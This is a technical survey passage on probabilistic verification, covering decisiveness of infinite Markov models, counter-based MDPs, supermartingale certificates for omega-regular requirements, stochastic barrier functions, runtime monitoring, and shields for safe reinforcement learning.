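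Faure, Finkel and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative coverability for probabilistic well-structured transition systems*, found that a smallest transition probability is not needed if a larger state is always at least as likely as a smaller one to move into any given upward-closed set. Among the finitely many minimal states from which the target is reachable, there is then a lowest probability of reaching it, and every larger state has at least that probability. The condition covers population models in which one individual can have any number of offspring. Recursive programs are harder because their chains are not decisive in general (*Introducing Divergence for Infinite Probabilistic Models*, 2023), and researchers use specialised methods for them.

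Decisiveness guarantees that path enumeration stops, but it doesn't bound the depth of the search. *Quantitative Reachability Properties Beyond Decisiveness* (Faure, Finkel and Ye, 2026) uses a system like the door example to show that, for some systems, no single depth works for every starting state. With λ = 0.1, a thousand outdated messages have an even chance of all being gone after about 69 steps, and a million after about 135. The paper also gives depths that can be calculated in advance. For lossy channels, these grow with the logarithm of 1/ε and of the size of the starting state. For counters, a depth of k·⌈log ε / log(1 − pᵏ)⌉ works from every starting state. With k = 3, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 13,809 steps. In the worst case, the number of states to explore is exponential in this depth, so the search can be slow even though its depth is known in advance.

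### Adding a controller

Bertrand and colleagues define two versions of decisiveness for MDPs with countably many states. Both require that the run almost surely reaches the target or a hopeless state under every memoryless deterministic policy. In the stricter version, a state is hopeless if no policy can reach the target from it. In the weaker version, it is hopeless if some policy can avoid the target for ever. If each state has finitely many actions, the stricter version makes it possible to approximate the highest probability of reaching the target, and the weaker version the lowest.

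The stricter version fails even on some finite MDPs. In the five-state example with the ramp and the pit, a robot can wait forever in s1, which isn't hopeless, so enumerating paths leaves the upper bound there at 1, as interval iteration did. Bertrand and colleagues avoid this by cutting the model off n steps from the start and solving the remaining finite MDP twice, counting the removed part first as failure and then as success. If the original MDP is finite, nothing is removed once n is large enough.

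If a controller chooses what to send and read while chance loses the messages, the lowest probability of reaching a given control state can be approximated. But limit-sure reachability, which asks whether the controller can bring the probability of reaching the state arbitrarily close to 1, is undecidable, unlike almost-sure reachability. The proof adds two actions. "Try" succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ when the queue holds n messages and otherwise fails for good, while "restart" returns to the beginning. If the queue can grow without limit, the controller can restart until it happens to build up a very long queue, and then try. If the queue can't grow beyond some length, every attempt has at least a fixed probability of failing. Limit-sure success is therefore possible exactly when the queue is unbounded, and no algorithm can decide whether it is for every lossy channel system.

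### Controllers with counters

*Qualitative Analysis of VASS-Induced MDPs* (Abdulla, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2015) studies MDPs induced by vector addition systems with states (VASS), which combine finitely many control states with counters. A step can increase or decrease the counters, but it is unavailable if it would make any of them negative. The objective is to reach a control state, or to visit it infinitely often, regardless of the counter values.

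In a version of one of their examples, a robot can charge its battery for as long as it likes, but can't return to the charger after leaving. Each attempt at its task uses one unit of charge and succeeds with probability one half. If the robot leaves with n units, it succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. It can therefore succeed limit-surely but not almost surely. In a finite MDP, a robot that can succeed limit-surely can also succeed almost surely.

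The table gives the results for any number of counters. In models without deadlocks, some step is always available.

| Question | Controller and chance change counters | Only chance does | Only the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure reachability or Büchi | undecidable | decidable without deadlocks, otherwise undecidable | decidable |
| Almost-sure reachability or Büchi | undecidable | undecidable | decidable |
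| Limit-sure reachability | undecidable | undecidable | decidable |
| Limit-sure Büchi | undecidable | undecidable | open in 2015 |

Two counters are enough for the undecidability results. In the proof, the controller simulates a program with two counters, for which the halting problem is undecidable. Adding and subtracting are easy to simulate, but the program also tests whether a counter is zero, and no step in the model can do that directly. Instead, the controller declares that the counter is zero, and a random step then either lets the program continue or subtracts one from the counter and moves to a trap. The subtraction is unavailable when the counter is zero, so the program always continues after a true declaration, while a false one leads to the trap with probability one half. If the program halts, a controller that makes only true declarations reaches the halting state on every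 run. If it doesn't, the controller can reach the halting state only after a false declaration, so its probability of success is at most one half. The same construction therefore proves undecidability for sure, almost-sure and limit-sure success.

If only random steps may change the counters, they must also carry out the program's subtractions. In models without deadlocks, the run stays in a loop until a random step subtracts. If the counter is positive, the run leaves the loop with probability one, and if it is zero, the run stays there for ever. This is enough for the almost-sure and limit-sure proofs but not for sure success, because even with a positive counter one possible run never leaves the loop.

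When only the controller can change the counters, extra units are never a disadvantage, since the controller can act as if it didn't have them. The winning region for almost-sure reachability is therefore upward-closed, so a finite list of minimal states describes it. Abdulla, Ciobanu and colleagues show that this yields a single N such that, from every state in the region, the controller has a path to the target of at most N steps, and no random transition along the way leaves the region. The probabilities of random transitions depend only on the control state, so they have a positive minimum, and the proof for finite MDPs still works.

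An algorithm still has to find the region, and the ordinary deletion loop may never stop. For the battery robot away from its charger, the loop would delete charge level 0, then 1, then 2, and so on, never reaching the result that no level wins. The team instead describes the region with a logical formula and applies an existing algorithm for two-player games with counters.

For limit-sure reachability, the algorithm explores the model until it returns to a control state with some counter higher than before and none lower. The controller could repeat the steps between the two visits to make that counter arbitrarily large, so the algorithm removes it. Once no counters are left, the model is finite, and limit-sure and almost-sure success coincide. In the battery example, removing the counter leaves a robot that can try any number of times.

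### When probability one is the harder question

Restricting a question to probability one makes it easier if a finite amount of information determines the answer. This information is the transition graph in a finite MDP, the support of the belief in a POMDP, and a finite list of minimal states in the decidable counter models. Without such information, deciding whether a probability is exactly one can be harder than approximating the probability.

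Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr give an example with no controller, in which a Markov chain simulates a two-counter program. Whenever the program tests a non-zero counter, the test wrongly returns "zero" with probability one half. The target is the set of states just after a wrong result. This set is upward-closed, because adding to the counter keeps the result wrong, so the chain is decisive for it. They also ensure that a program that never halts tests non-zero counters infinitely often. The run therefore reaches the target with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴷ if the program halts after K such tests, and with probability one if it never halts.

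Following the program through 20 such tests is enough to approximate this probability to within one in a million. Deciding whether it is exactly one would require solving the halting problem. In these chains, seven tests are enough to check a threshold of 0.99. But if the model starts the program only with probability 0.99 and otherwise stops, checking that threshold becomes undecidable.

It is nevertheless decidable whether a counter chain visits an upward-closed target infinitely often with probability one. The answer depends only on whether the chain can reach a state from which the target is unreachable. Whether the chain reaches the target at least once with probability one depends on whether it can reach such a state while avoiding the target, and avoiding the target here means performing every zero test correctly.

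## Supermartingale certificates for continuous and unbounded systems

No algorithm can decide every probability-one question about systems with counters, but an engineer can often prove the answer for a particular system. The proof is a function that assigns each state a number, roughly the amount of work left, which falls on average at every step. The method also works for continuous quantities such as temperature and position.

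For the robot with the job list, suppose a new job arrives with probability 0.4 at each step and the robot otherwise finishes one. Let W(x) = x, where x is the number of jobs. Until the list is empty, W falls by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per step on average. W can't go below zero, so starting from x jobs, its total average fall is at most x. The robot therefore needs at most x/0.2 = 5x steps on average to empty the list. A time with a finite average is finite with probability one, so the robot almost surely finishes.

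A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value never exceeds its present value, and W is a supermartingale certificate. One can check it by examining a single step from each state, without following any runs. The certificate also works when the probabilities are uncertain. If the robot finishes a job with probability at least 0.55 at each step, W falls by at least 0.1 per step on average and the bound becomes 10x, even if the probability changes from step to step.

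### Certificates for endless requirements

A Streett pair consists of two sets of states, A and B. A run satisfies the pair if it visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. For a Büchi objective, A contains all states and B is the target. For a coBüchi objective, A is the bad set and B is empty. Deterministic automata with finitely many Streett pairs can express every omega-regular requirement, so an engineer can take the product of the system and the automaton and prove each pair separately.

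Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, define a Streett supermartingale as a function V that is never negative and changes as follows in one step, for some positive constants ε and M:

- From a state in A but not in B, V falls by at least ε on average.
- From a state in B, V rises by at most M on average.
- From any other state, V does not rise on average.

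If such a function exists, the system satisfies the pair with probability one. The paper derives this from a convergence theorem by Robbins and Siegmund, but a counting argument also works. If we follow a run until just before its (k + 1)th visit to B, or forever if there is no such visit, the visits to B add at most k·M to V on average. Since V can't go below zero, the average number of visits to A outside B is at most (V(start) + k·M)/ε. This is finite, so the runs that visit B at most k times but A infinitely often have probability zero. This holds for every k, and a countable union of sets of probability zero has probability zero, so the runs that visit B finitely often but A infinitely often have probability zero.

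In one of their examples, a process starts at 0 and makes a single random choice. With probability 0.5 it counts upwards through 1, 2, 3 and so on, and otherwise it goes through −1, −3, −5 and so on. The requirement is to visit even numbers infinitely often or to stay negative from some point on. Each half holds with probability only 0.5, so neither can be proved separately to hold with probability 1. For the whole requirement, let A be the set of numbers from 0 upwards and B the set of even numbers, and let V be 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones. V falls by 1 at each positive odd number, rises by 1 at each even number the process visits, and stays the same at the negative numbers it visits.

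The conditions need to hold only on a supporting invariant, a set that contains the starting state and the run never leaves. In another example, a controller must bring a number x from 100 into the range from −1 to 1 and keep it there forever, without letting it drop below −1 on the way. At each step the controller halves x, and a disturbance adds a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1. The automaton stays in a state q0 while it reads numbers of at least 1, and moves to q1 when it reads a number in that range. A number below −1 leads to a failure state. The run must visit q0 and the failure state only finitely often.

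Let V be x + 1 in q0 and 0 in q1. The invariant requires x to be at least −0.2 in q0 and between −0.2 and 0.9 in q1, and it excludes the failure state. While x is at least 1, V falls on average by at least 0.5, from x + 1 to 0.5·x + 1. Once x is below 1, the automaton moves to q1 and V drops to 0 from at least 0.8. The certificate proves the requirement, but it gives a loose bound of 101/0.5 = 202 on the average number of steps in q0, since x always drops below 1 after exactly seven steps.

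### Finding a certificate with a solver

A program can search for such a function if someone fixes its form, for example V = a·x + b with a separate a and b for each automaton state. The conditions then become statements such as "for every x ≥ 1, 0.5·x + 1 ≤ (x + 1) − 0.5". Farkas' lemma removes the need to check every x separately. If some linear inequalities have a common solution and imply another linear inequality, then adding up multiples of them proves it. Here, multiplying x ≥ 1 by 0.5 gives 0.5·x ≥ 0.5, which rearranges to the required inequality. The program therefore searches for the multipliers along with the unknown coefficients, and it can search for the invariant and the controller at the same time.

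Abate and colleagues tested a prototype on eleven small problems and solved each in under 30 seconds. In one, a room loses heat to its surroundings at 280 kelvin, and random fluctuations change its temperature by 0.1 kelvin per step. The program had to find a linear controller that eventually brings the room to between 292 and 298 kelvin and keeps it there. It found the controller, the invariant and the certificate together in 4.11 seconds. On a harder requirement for a heated room, supplying the invariant cut the time from 28.58 to 4.64 seconds.

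### True requirements that older rules miss

A proof rule is complete if every system that meets a requirement has a certificate for it. Streett supermartingales in this form are not complete. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe, Ichtchenko and Roy, 2026) shows this with a casino example. A gambler starts with one dollar and wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a coin, and the casino lends without limit. The coin is fair except while the gambler is in debt, when the gambler wins only, say, 40% of the tosses. The gambler almost surely ends up in debt forever, but no Streett supermartingale in this form can prove it.

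The gambler almost surely ends up in debt forever. A fair random walk almost surely reaches −1, and from there the gambler gets back to zero with probability only 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. Each spell in debt is therefore permanent with probability at least 1/3, so one of them almost surely is. But no Streett supermartingale can certify this. Such a certificate would put a finite bound on the average number of tosses made while solvent, and that average is infinite because a fair walk's average time to reach −1 is infinite.

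Abate, Giacobbe, Ichtchenko and Roy make the rule complete by splitting the requirement. For a pair (A, B), they look for a region I that the run should stay in and an absorbing region J, which lies inside I and outside A. "Absorbing" is weaker here than for a single state, because the run may leave J. The regions must have two properties:

- From every state in J, the probability of ever returning to A is at most some fixed γ < 1.
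- From every state in I, the run almost surely goes on to visit B or J, or leaves I.

The probability that the system satisfies the pair is then at least the probability that it stays in I forever. A run that stays in I and visits B only finitely often almost surely keeps visiting J. The probability of going from J back to A k times is at most γᵏ, which tends to zero, so the run almost surely visits A only finitely often.

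For the casino, I contains every state, J is debt and A is solvency. Two functions prove the properties:

| Function | In debt by k dollars | With w ≥ 0 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds the chance of becoming solvent again | (2/3)ᵏ | 1 |
| Proves that the gambler falls into debt | 0 | w + 1 |

While the gambler is in debt, the chance bound is at most 2/3 and doesn't rise on average. The other function doesn't fall on average while the gambler is solvent, so the argument for the job list doesn't apply. The proof instead uses a rule for almost-sure termination by McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2018). Under this rule, the function must never rise on average and must always have some chance of dropping, here by 1 with probability one half. Both the size of the drop and its probability may shrink as the function grows. A supermartingale that never goes below zero almost surely stays below some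 bound, which varies from run to run. From anywhere below a given bound, the probability of enough consecutive drops to reach zero has a positive minimum, so a run that stays below the bound almost surely reaches zero.

A suitable J always exists when the requirement holds with probability one. One such J is the set of all states of I outside A from which the probability of returning to A is at most one half. If the requirement holds with a lower probability, the method can prove a bound as close to the true value as desired. The splitting also works for continuous systems, but the certificates are complete only when the state space is countable, because the termination rules are complete only in that case. Abate, Giacobbe, Ichtchenko and Roy leave open whether the splitting extends to MDPs and how to automate the search.

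A complete rule does not provide an algorithm that always finds a proof. The Markov chain that simulates a two-counter program almost surely reaches its target exactly when the program never halts, and a certificate exists in every such case. If an algorithm could always find and check one, we could run it in parallel with the program to decide whether the program halts, which no algorithm can do for every two-counter program.

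### Letting the function go below zero

Requiring certificates to be nonnegative also rules out many simple functions. Suppose a program subtracts 1 from x, then 2, then 3, and so on, stopping once x is negative. The function x falls by at least 1 in every round, but the last subtraction can take it far below zero. Using the larger of x + 1 and 0 as the certificate fixes this, but that function is not a polynomial, and most tools search among polynomials.

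For probabilistic programs, simply dropping the demand gives wrong proofs. Takisaka, Qing and Zhang (2026), in *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification*, recall a program that starts with x = 0 and stops once x is negative. In round n, it sets x to −2ⁿ⁺¹ with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ and otherwise leaves it at 0. On average x falls by 1 in every round, because the drops grow larger as they become rarer, yet the program stops with a probability of only about 0.42.

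Takisaka and colleagues allow V to be negative under conditions that exclude such cases. V must still be at least zero on A. Outside A and B, it may be negative, but if it is, it must also be negative at the next step. V has no conditions on B. They prove this rule correct if V is a polynomial and each step randomises at most one variable or branch, using a finite list of distributions with bounded range. Under these restrictions, a polynomial that is rarely but deeply negative must be very large on average. For example, if x is uniform between 0 and 1, then 4ᵗ·x − 2ᵗ is negative with probability only 1/2ᵗ. Its negative part always averages one half, but its overall average grows roughly like 4ᵗ/2. V must keep falling on average, so it can't keep taking such values.

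Their rule also allows the average fall on A to shrink as V grows, with no further restriction if V is never negative. A single function is then enough for the casino example. Let V be 1 + √(w + 1) with w ≥ 0 dollars and 2·(2/3)ᵏ with a debt of k dollars. With no money, V is 2, and its average after one toss is about 1.87. With more money, the average fall is smaller but still positive, and in debt V stays the same on average.

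The team tested the search on 85 programs, each in two randomised versions, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The team took the programs from a collection for ordinary verification and left out tasks in which the original program violates its requirement.

| Functions allowed | Problems solved out of 170 |
|---|---|
| Never negative | 88 |
| May be negative, but negative values stay negative | 122 |
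| May be negative, but can't rise on any possible step outside A and B | 128 |
| Either kind of relaxed function | 134 |

The solver handled more problems with the stricter of the two relaxed conditions because that condition's constraints were easier to solve. All these tests required the certificate's value to decrease by a fixed amount, so they don't show how much it would help to let the decrease shrink.

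### Neural networks as certificates

Low-degree polynomials often can't describe progress under a controller that is itself a neural network. Researchers therefore train a second network as the certificate. Training only reduces violations at sampled states, so a separate program has to check the result:

1. The learner trains a network W on sample states and penalises it wherever W does not fall enough on average. It can adjust the controller at the same time.
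2. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole region. It computes bounds at the points of a grid and covers the states in between with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change.
3. If the verifier finds states that violate a condition, the learner adds them to its training data and tries again. If there are none, W is a proof.

The grid limits how many dimensions the system can have. Suppose that W falls by 0.1 on average at every grid point, and that this fall changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. Every state then has to be within 0.01 of a grid point. A region of width 2 needs 100 points in one dimension, 100 million in four and a trillion in six.

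High probability thresholds make the check even harder. If a controller must reach its goal and avoid bad states with probability 0.999999, the usual certificate has to be a million times as large at bad states as at the start, so it changes very quickly in between. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops, Junges and colleagues (2025) train the network to represent the certificate's logarithm, which turns a factor of a million into a difference of about 14. With this change and tighter Lipschitz bounds, they verify neural controllers for reach-avoid requirements with thresholds as high as 99.9999%.

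### Certificates from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning already produces a function on states that measures progress, called the value function. It gives the expected total reward that a policy collects from each state, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below one. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) show in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* how to choose rewards so that the value function gives a Streett supermartingale.

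In their basic design, the policy receives a reward of 1 for each step in B or in a state from which it will never visit A or B again. The total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), and the certificate is W = 1/(1 − γ) − V, where V is the value. W is the reward the policy loses on steps outside the rewarded states.

Suppose the robot at the foot of the ramp follows "always try", with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each step in the goal g. The value of g is 10, and the value V of s0 satisfies V = 0.9·(0.1·10 + 0.9·V), so V ≈ 4.74. W is therefore about 5.26 in s0 and 0 in g. After one step from s0, the average of W is 0.9 × 5.26 ≈ 4.74, a fall of about 0.53. Dividing 5.26 by this fall gives an upper bound of 10 on the average number of attempts, which equals the exact average.

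The value of s0 under "rush" is higher, at 0.9 × 0.99 × 10 = 8.91. A learner that maximises value would therefore choose "rush", although only "always try" succeeds with probability one. It would prefer "try" only if γ were above about 0.9989. The certificate check rejects "rush" because the robot may land in the pit x, where W stays at 10, although W should decrease in every state other than the goal.

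The theorem assumes a supporting invariant from which the policy almost surely reaches the rewarded states, and a single upper bound on the average time this takes, valid for every state in A outside B. To use the basic design, an engineer may have to know which set of states the policy will never leave. An alternative design avoids this by rewarding visits to B, penalising visits to A outside B, and applying the discount only at those visits. It requires a bound on the average number of visits to A before the next visit to B, and a large enough reward relative to the penalty. Checking a finished certificate requires none of these assumptions, because the proof is valid whenever W passes the check at every state of an invariant.

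The team tested both designs on a 20-by-20 grid with walls, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight requirements, they took one policy that succeeds with probability 1 and another that doesn't, and computed the values exactly. All eight good policies passed the check and all eight bad ones failed. The model checker PRISM independently computed a probability of 1 for each good policy and between 0.02 and 0.83 for the bad ones.

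These models are small enough for a model checker, so the tests confirm the theorem but don't show that the method works on systems a model checker can't handle, where it is most needed. On a continuous system, a network would only approximate the value, and small errors could invalidate the check. For example, if a policy is certain to reach the goal in exactly 100 steps and γ = 0.9, W falls by only about 0.00003 in the first step. Abate and colleagues leave open how such errors would affect the method.

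### Noise without a limit

The controller that halves x keeps it between −1 and 1 forever because the disturbance never exceeds 0.1. Many models instead use Gaussian noise, which can be arbitrarily large. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the controller sets a number at each step, and the next value of x is that number plus the noise. The chance that x lands outside the range is smallest when the number is 0, and even then it is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. Like the patrol robot's unavoidable risk, this one recurs, so x almost surely leaves the range eventually. Every controller, including the one that halves x, therefore meets the requirement with probability zero.

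The same is true of any bounded safe set if Gaussian noise acts in every direction at every step, so a useful guarantee must be limited to a fixed number of steps. Let F(x) = e^(25·(x² − 1)), which is at least 1 outside the range. Inside it, a calculation with the Gaussian distribution shows that F rises by at most 5.8 × 10⁻¹² per step on average. If we stop the process when x leaves the range, F is at least 1 at that moment, so the probability of having left can't exceed the average of F. Starting from 0, x therefore leaves the range within a million steps with probability at most about 0.000006. The true probability is below one in 100 billion.

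A bound can hold over unlimited time when the system moves away from danger or can finish its task. If F is at least 1 outside the safe set and does not rise on average inside it, the probability of ever leaving is at most F(start). For a casino customer who owes k dollars, F = (2/3)ᵏ, so a customer who owes ten dollars has at most a (2/3)¹⁰ chance, or about 0.017, of ever being solvent again. Two CAV 2025 papers give certificates for lower bounds on the probability of satisfying any omega-regular requirement: *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* by Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, and *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-Regular Verification and Control* by Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues.

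### A published safety theorem that was wrong

Control engineers often prove safety with a barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Without noise, the system stays safe if h never decreases at a rate greater than its current value. The permitted rate tends to zero near the boundary, so h can shrink exponentially but never reaches zero. The 2021 paper *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* applied this condition to the average rate of change of h in systems with continuous random noise, and concluded that such systems stay safe with probability one.

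*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted this. Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a fair random walk, is a counterexample. Let the safe set be x > 0 and let h(x) = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, so the condition holds everywhere. Brownian motion still reaches zero almost surely, because the condition doesn't limit fluctuations around the average.

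Clark and Fan also proved that a related theorem, for functions that grow to infinity at the boundary, is correct, although its original proof had the same flaw. Controllers based on such functions can need unlimited force. For example, a push of c/x at distance x keeps standard Brownian motion away from zero only if c is at least one half, so the push grows without limit as x approaches zero. Real motors have a maximum force, and a controller with limited force can't guarantee safety with probability one if the noise stays equally strong up to the boundary.

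### Watching a certificate at run time

Even a correct proof depends on the model of the system, so engineers may want to monitor the certificate's value while the controller runs. A single rise does not show that the model is wrong. In the job list example, W(x) = x is a valid certificate, yet it rises in 40% of steps. A monitor can instead check for a much larger rise, because a supermartingale that is never negative has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. If a robot that starts with five jobs ever has 500, either the model is wrong or an event with a probability of at most 1% has occurred.

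The monitor can detect smaller errors by averaging the change in W over many steps. W should fall by at least 0.2 per step on average, and each step changes it by exactly 1. If the model is right, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average fall over 922 steps with a non-empty list is below 0.1 with probability less than 1%. The monitor can pool steps from several runs to collect enough data, but any finite sample can still miss a rare danger.

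A monitor can also help improve the controller. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2025) used the violations that a monitor found as new training data for both the controller and its certificate. The method is meant for systems with unknown dynamics, where a verifier can't check the certificate over the whole region. The retrained controllers were safe more often in tests, but without that check their safety remains unproven.

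## Shields that hold a learning agent to a probability-one requirement

A shield removes dangerous actions before a controller can choose them, whereas a monitor can only report that something has gone wrong. Researchers use shields mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy. An untrained agent chooses more or less at random, so it discovers that an action is dangerous by taking it. If the robot at the foot of the ramp tosses a coin between "try" and "rush", it falls into the pit in about nine of every thousand training runs. A large penalty for falling would teach it to avoid "rush", but only after some falls.

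### Blocking every action that may lead out

To build a shield, an engineer first computes the winning region, for example with the deletion loop. In each state of the region, the shield allows only the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the region, and the agent chooses freely among them. In the five-state example with goal g, the region consists of s0 and g. In s0 the shield allows "try" and blocks "rush" because "rush" may lead to the pit.

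An agent that starts in the region can never leave it, no matter how it learns or how badly it chooses, so the guarantee holds throughout training. The agent always has an action available because the loop deletes every state that has none left.

The shield depends on the requirement. If the robot only has to avoid the pit, the region also contains s1 and s2, and the shield lets the robot move from s2 to s1, where it can only stand still or risk falling into the pit. A shield for reaching g excludes such dead ends, but it provides no action for a robot that starts in s2.

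The winning region depends only on the transition graph, so the engineer can compute it without knowing the probabilities. This suits reinforcement learning, where the agent usually starts without them. Finding out that a robot may slide back is often easier than finding out how often it will. The winning region doesn't depend on the rewards either, so the same shield works for any task with the same requirement.

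The graph does have to be right. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that a reach-avoid shield carries over to any system with exactly the same possible transitions. For avoidance alone, the model may contain extra transitions, provided that it contains every real one. (Their informal summary states this condition backwards, but the formal definition is correct.) An engineer who only needs avoidance can therefore add every doubtful transition, but this makes the shield more cautious, and sometimes no shield exists at all. For example, adding a doubtful transition from "try" to the pit leaves the robot with no allowed action in s0.

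### Growing a winning region when states are hidden

A robot that can't observe its state can track the support of its belief instead. The shield then allows an action only if every possible next support is in the winning region. Junges and colleagues compared two ways of computing this region.

The first encodes the belief-support MDP with decision diagrams and passes it to the model checker Storm. With limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory, it finished on only three of twelve test models.

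Working with supports alone can also give a wrong answer, even if the robot can recognise its goal. Suppose the intermittent microphone at the two doors can pick up the dock only when the dock is on the left. The support {L, R} then has a path to {L} and on to the goal, so the deletion loop keeps the support. But if the dock is on the right, the robot hears nothing however long it listens and can never rule out L, so no policy succeeds with probability one. As with the two radio channels, the algorithm has to check that every state in the support has its own path to the goal.

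The second method does this with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of constraints. The variables record which actions the policy may take after each signal and which states the robot may reach. The constraints are:

1. After each signal, the policy has at least one action.
2. If the robot may reach a state, it may also reach every possible outcome of the policy's actions there.
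3. The robot reaches no bad state.
4. Each reached state outside the goal has a rank, and at least one outcome of the policy's actions there has a lower rank.

The ranks ensure that every reached state has a path to the goal. They are real numbers, so the solver must also handle simple arithmetic. A solution describes a policy that depends only on the latest signal, and the reached states that share a signal form a winning support.

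Such a policy has no memory, and many tasks need some. In one maze, three corridors that look alike lead south from a passage. The middle corridor ends at the goal, and the other two end in bad states. A robot that may be in either outer corridor has to go north first and later go south in the middle one, although it receives the same signal in all three.

Junges and colleagues solve this with shortcuts. The solver first finds a policy that wins from the passage. The method then adds a shortcut, a new action that means "follow this policy from now on" and counts as success in states where the policy wins and as failure elsewhere. In the next round, the solver finds that the robot can leave the outer corridors by going north and then taking the shortcut. Each round adds supports, so the region grows backwards from the goal.

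The engineer can stop after any round, because the region is already valid and further rounds only enlarge it. The deletion loop instead shrinks its region, so its result is valid only once it has finished. The method is sound but not complete, since it can miss supports from which a policy needs more memory than the shortcuts provide. Adding memory states to the model makes the method complete, but also enlarges the model.

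The method finished on all twelve models. These are the results for the second instance of each type:

| Task on a grid | States | Belief supports | Supports in the region | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks: collect a valuable rock but no dangerous one | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 |
| Refuel: cross the grid without running out of energy | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 3 |
| Evade: escape from a faster robot | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 613 |
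| Avoid: keep away from patrols | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 |
| Intercept: catch a robot before it leaves | 4,705 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁴ | 86 |
| Obstacle: find the exit among traps | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 30 |

The program can store such large regions because every non-empty subset of a winning support is also winning, so it needs to keep only the largest winning supports. Junges and colleagues report that the regions were the largest possible on their benchmarks, although the decision-diagram method used for comparison finished on only three models.

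Finding a single winning policy for the starting position is quicker. For the Avoid model in the table, it took 40 seconds, but the resulting region was about four million times smaller. A small region makes a shield too restrictive, because the shield blocks safe actions that the solver hasn't yet covered.

### A shield cannot make the agent move

If the robot in s0 can also wait, it can obey the shield forever without reaching g. An agent can learn to behave this way. In the Avoid task, Carr and colleagues found that an agent without a shield learned to stay in a corner out of the patrols' reach. Its average reward was −100, whereas the best policy would have earned 991.

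Almost-sure reaching therefore needs an assumption about the agent. A policy is fair if it takes each allowed action infinitely often in every situation that recurs forever. In a fully observed model, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often form an end component with probability one. If the policy is fair, this component includes every action the shield allows in its states. Each state of the region has a path to the goal through allowed actions, so the component must contain the goal. The same argument works for hidden states when applied to pairs of a state and a support, provided that every state in every support has its own path to the goal through allowed actions.

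Carr and colleagues note that a policy is fair if it gives every allowed action a positive probability. This is true for a fixed memoryless policy, but many learning agents explore less over time. If the probability of "try" shrinks fast enough, the robot may wait forever, just as the robot that retried with ever smaller probabilities might never dock. An agent that always takes the action it rates highest after training may not be fair either.

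An engineer can restore fairness by making the controller pick an allowed action at random in, say, 5% of steps. A robot that otherwise always waits in s0 would then try in 2.5% of steps and need 400 steps on average to reach g. This satisfies the probability-one requirement, but a shield for reaching the goal by a deadline may be more useful. The engineer doesn't need fairness if the requirement is only avoidance.

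### Effects on learning

Carr and colleagues tested shields on the six tasks in the table with five deep reinforcement learning methods: DQN, DDQN, PPO, discrete SAC and REINFORCE. For REINFORCE, they counted violations over 5,000 training episodes, with at most one violation per episode, and averaged the counts over the tasks.

| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
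|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the proof, since the simulated tasks had the same transition graph as the model used to build the shield. The last two rows cover agents whose shield was removed, which ended the guarantee. Agents that lost the shield gradually kept most of its safe behaviour, while those that lost it suddenly had come to rely on it.

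Shields often made learning faster too. In the Obstacle task, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps. With a shield it can't crash, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps, so it receives the reward for success much earlier. Giving the agent its current support also sped up learning, but unshielded agents with this information still took unsafe actions.

The benefit varied between tasks and learning methods. In Evade, a shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the goal from about 1% to only 8% and improved the trained agent slightly. The risky actions in that task seldom caused a collision, and there was usually an equally good safe action. In Intercept, DQN and DDQN had difficulty finding the best policy even with a shield.

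In Refuel, a shield could reduce the agent's reward. It sent the robot back to recharge whenever going on might leave it without energy, so the robot sometimes needed several attempts to get across. When episodes lasted fewer than about 13 steps, agents without a shield earned more by taking the risk. The shield was over-cautious if only average reward matters, but the unshielded agents sometimes ran out of energy, which the requirement forbids.

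### Larger models

Some robots plan while they act instead of learning a policy in advance. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds shields to the planner POMCP, which simulates thousands of possible futures before each action. The shields remove unsafe actions either from the immediate decision alone or from the simulated futures as well.

The second option usually earned more. In a Refuel model with 1,081 states, its average return was 934, compared with −248 for the first. Reaching the target earned 1,000, so robots using the first option probably seldom reached it. The planner misjudges the value of each current action when its simulations include actions that the shield will later block. Sheng and colleagues write that staying in the winning region guarantees the whole reach-avoid requirement, but without fairness it guarantees only avoidance.

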